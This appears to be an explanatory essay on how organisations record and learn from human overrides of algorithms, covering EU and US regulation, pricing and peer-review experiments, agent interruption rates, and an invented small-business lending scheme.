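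The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of American national banks, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time. It says regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

### A power to disregard the machine

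The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override "high-risk" AI systems, but it contains much less about what happens after an override. Article 14 requires companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. The high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that assess companies.

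Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to learn from overrides. Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically and their makers to monitor performance after sale. A maker could use overrides in that monitoring, but the Act does not require it to count them or check whether the override or the recommendation was right. Article 14 therefore mainly reflects the view that the practitioner should have the final say, while the European banking rules come closer to treating overrides as reports of faults in the model.

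The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The timetable was still open in February, according to slides for banks by GLC Europe (2026). Article 14 binds consumer lenders from the original date unless the delay became law before then.

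#### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can reliably recognise an algorithm's mistakes, which they often cannot. Requiring officials to oversee an algorithm when they lack this ability offers false reassurance. It can also justify the use of a faulty algorithm and shift the blame to the person who failed to correct it. Green would require a government agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review before using the algorithm.

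Studies of people working with algorithms give Green's objection some support. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, algorithms alone, and people with algorithmic help. People with algorithmic help performed best in only 16 of the articles. A later meta-analysis found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

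However, people's ability to oversee an algorithm depends partly on how it gives them advice. In an online experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, and different people received advice from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that its advice would change decisions only where people were unsure. People who used it did better than people without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone. The participants were not real hiring managers, but the result suggests that the failures Green describes are not inevitable.

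Another reply is that average accuracy is the wrong test, because someone who usually makes an algorithm's decisions slightly worse may still notice when it fails completely. Most experiments use a working algorithm and so cannot measure this benefit, but the Allegheny hotline workers showed some sign of it during the glitch. This supports keeping someone who can intervene, but it does not justify a rule that assumes intervention will work. An agency that followed Green's advice would need evidence that intervention works, which it could gather by recording overrides and checking a sample of accepted recommendations.

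### Which overrides to investigate

Sorting an override log by person is easy, but the number of times someone overrides a model can mislead, since it did not separate the stronger bail judges from the weaker ones. FICO, which sells credit scores, advises lenders in *Model Management Best Practices* to find out why an underwriter overrides so often. The underwriter may not understand the score, may have noticed that it is getting worse, or may be using information the score leaves out, and each of these calls for a different response.

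The reasons people give for overrides point more directly to a fault, as the hospital comments about digoxin and carvedilol did. But people can give a reason they think their manager will accept, or choose the first option on a menu. Their reasons are also limited by what they understand. The Allegheny workers could not have reported that the database was returning zeros, because they did not know.

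Sorting overrides by kind of case can reveal faults that nobody has described, provided the organisation chooses the groups in advance. The ECB expects banks' models to work adequately within important groups, such as industries, countries, company sizes and borrowers with past late payments, so a bank can check overrides in the same groups. A fault that affects an unexpected combination of cases may still go unnoticed.

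#### Predicting which overrides will help

An organisation can also use a model to predict which overrides are worth following. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tried this on about 700,000 products. Its software forecasts demand at 15 possible discounts and chooses one for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in part of the range, such as men's outdoor clothing, can replace the software's choice with a larger discount. They set the same discount in every country because they have too many products to price each market separately.

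Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked the managers' proposals by comparing the profit margins that the company's forecasts predicted at the human price and at the algorithm's price. In the first experiment, they took the worse half of the proposals, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random share of them for 15 days without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because, at the managers' prices, losses on some of these products offset profits on others.

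The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked all overrides in the treatment group regardless of their predicted quality. Among products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit. However, blocking the half of overrides with higher predicted quality reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, although the estimated increase was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

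Huelden and colleagues suggest that safety limits explain why the algorithm could rate a price as good without having chosen it. Zalando restricts how far the algorithm can move a price from one week to the next, since a bad forecast could otherwise cause a drastic mistake. A manager who wants a bigger discount can exceed the limit, and the algorithm may forecast that this discount would be profitable. If this explanation is right, many of the good overrides would show that the limits were too tight for some products, a fault that Zalando could correct in the algorithm.

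The filter evaluates each override using the same forecasts that the override may be correcting. If a manager proposes a discount after hearing that a style is about to go out of fashion, and the forecast does not include this information, the filter may rate the discount as a mistake. A hospital that used the Glasgow-Blatchford score to decide which admissions to allow would have the same problem with patients on blood thinners. Zalando's method worked on average, but it was least able to identify the overrides that were based on the most new information.

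Two weeks is also a short time to judge discounts. A manager may accept a lower profit now to avoid unsold coats in spring, and neither experiment lasted long enough to measure this.

### When to ask a person

Reviewers' time is limited, so some organisations use a model to decide which cases, or which parts of a case, a person should examine. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the natural rule of calling someone in where the model and the person are most likely to disagree can waste reviews.

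Suppose an AI scores research papers for clarity and rigour. It always scores clarity three points higher than a human reviewer would. It gives every paper 6 for rigour, while the reviewer gives half of them 4 and the other half 8.

| | Clarity | Rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement | 3 points | 2 points |
| Can the AI's score predict the human score? | Yes, subtract 3 | No |
| Value of asking the reviewer | None | High, if rigour affects the final decision |

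A rule based on expected disagreement would ask about clarity, although anyone who knows about the AI's bias can already work out the answer. Tan and colleagues measure the value of asking about one aspect of a case as

value = *β*² × *v*

where *v* is how much the human's judgments vary after taking the AI's assessments into account, and *β* is how strongly this remaining variation predicts the outcome. If either is zero, the question is worthless. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and measures the gain in prediction. Boundary regret, by contrast, counts only changes of action.

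The researchers tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, trying to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a scale of 1 to 10. Language models assessed ten aspects of every paper. The models rated papers far too favorably, and GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Much of this error was consistent enough to correct without human input. GPT-5-mini's average error was 1.87 points when it scored papers directly, and it fell to about 0.70 when the researchers fitted a formula to its assessments of the ten aspects.

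Adding human judgments on just three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) reduced the error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human judgments on all ten aspects without the AI. With two aspects, choosing those with the largest expected disagreement was little better than choosing at random, and left an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the formula's choice. Always asking about the same three aspects worked as well as the formula, so this conference would have gained nothing from choosing different questions for each paper.

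The researchers used a language model to extract answers to these questions from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers, and the same reviews supplied the scores they were trying to predict. When they used one reviewer's judgments to predict the others' scores, two or three aspects still captured most of the benefit, though somewhat less than before. The researchers also chose questions within a case, so their results are only indirect evidence about which whole cases a lender or hospital should review.

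A rule of this kind can also leave out subjects that are rare but important. Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such subjects, and that organisations fully review a random sample of cases to catch errors in the parts that only the AI examined.

### Rejecting and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes a task, so a person can reject a proposed action, interrupt the agent or undo its work later. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let it work without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

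A user who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, but a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. The higher interruption rate among experienced users therefore does not mean that they met more errors or trusted the agent less. For the same reason, comparing interruption rates between users, or between products with different approval settings, is a poor way to judge which agent works better.

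People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to error, such as remembering a requirement, changing their mind or losing patience. A turn may go uninterrupted because it was correct or because nobody was watching. The figures can therefore show how people's supervision changes with experience, but not override precision or error capture. To estimate those, a company would have to check a sample of both interrupted and uninterrupted work. This should be easier for code than for loans, because a programmer can often test the agent's version even after rejecting it.

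### A scheme for a lender

The following invented example combines these methods. A lender receives 10,000 applications a year from small businesses. Ten officers make the final decisions, and they override the model 400 times. In 250 cases they refuse applicants the model would approve, which the Open Risk Manual, an online reference on financial risk, calls a high-side override. In the other 150 they approve applicants the model would refuse, a low-side override.

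A default costs the lender nine times what a good loan earns, so it should lend only to applicants whose risk of default is below 10%.

#### What the lender logs and samples

For every application, the lender records the model's version, inputs, score and recommendation, along with the officer's decision and the eventual outcome. Officers who override the model also write a sentence about what they know that may be missing from its inputs. In a random tenth of cases, officers give their own view before they see the recommendation, so that the lender can tell whether they agree with the model or defer to it.

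When there are many refusals of this kind, FICO suggests approving a small share to see how they turn out. This lender picks 50 of the 250 at random and lends to them anyway. It also asks a second officer to review 200 of the 9,600 cases in which the recommendation was accepted, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If 6 of the 200 rest on wrong data, roughly 290 of the 9,600 probably do, though the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 520.

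Once the loans have had time to go bad, the results are as follows.

| Override | Outcomes seen | Model's predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused against the model's advice | 50 of 250 | 4% | 24% (12 loans) |
| Approved against its advice: haulage firms | 40 of 40 | 30% | 12.5% (5 loans) |
| Approved against its advice: other firms | 110 of 110 | 20% | 20% (22 loans) |

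#### What starts an inquiry into the model

The lender should keep obeying the refusals because 24% of these applicants would have defaulted, well above the break-even rate of 10%, even though most of them would have been good customers. With 50 loans the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the plausible range is still above 10%. The test cost as much as the profit on 70 good loans (12 × 9 − 38). Since the model had predicted a default rate of only 4%, the lender should also investigate what the officers noticed that the model's prediction did not reflect.

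The lender had decided in advance to monitor overrides by industry and to open an inquiry when an industry's override rate reached three times the average for other firms. Officers overrode 12% of recommendations for haulage firms, against 3.7% for all other firms, so haulage passed the threshold before any of the firms defaulted. Many of the officers' notes mention a signed delivery contract.

Approving the 40 haulage firms lost slightly more than it earned, because 5 of them defaulted, and that 12.5% default rate is above the break-even rate. But the model had predicted 12 defaults, and if its predictions were right, there would be 5 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The officers' decisions therefore showed that the model was probably missing an input. The lender should test whether delivery contracts predict repayment in other loans, and add them to the model if they do.

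Even without a pattern of overrides, the lender should open an inquiry if the random review finds too many errors in accepted recommendations, or if a single note describes a verifiable fault, such as a missing tax record.

#### What limits an officer's discretion

The loans that officers approved for other firms lost money and defaulted at exactly the rate the model had predicted, so there is no sign here that the officers knew anything useful. The lender should cap the size of these loans or require a second signature. The rule should apply to all ten officers because the results do not distinguish between them.

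Limits on one person need much more evidence. Each officer approves about 15 loans a year against the model's advice, and 18% of all such loans default. Even if all ten officers were equally good, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look reckless in a given year, with 6 or more defaults out of 15. Over three years, the chance that at least one would have 16 or more defaults out of 45 is only about 4%. The lender could therefore review an officer's files after one bad year, but restrict that officer only after a longer record. If an officer makes an unusually high number of overrides, the lender should only talk to them about it.

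#### Objections from each side

The 150 approvals lost the equivalent of the profit on 120 good loans. People who think overrides are mostly mistakes would say that the lender paid too much to learn what it should have assumed. It could have blocked these overrides from the beginning, as Zalando did with the overrides it expected to do worst, and allowed only a small random sample to test the officers' judgment. But it would then have had fewer loan outcomes from haulage firms, and might have taken years longer to find the missing input.

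People who think practitioners should have the final say would object most to the 50 test loans, which the lender made even though its own officers thought them unwise. Twelve of the businesses defaulted. These critics would also distrust any limit based on averages, because an officer who discovers that an applicant's main customer has just gone bankrupt should not have to wait for similar cases to accumulate. The lender can partly meet this objection by keeping refusals based on specific, verified facts out of the lottery, but its estimate would then no longer apply to those cases.

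Because the lender uses the same log to investigate the model and to decide which officers to restrict, fear of blame could keep officers from recording their doubts. That would make overrides less useful as fault reports. The lender could remove names before the log reaches the people who investigate the model, and restrict officers only on the basis of loan outcomes. These steps would only partly protect honest reporting, because an officer who approves a doubtful loan still risks a default on their own record.
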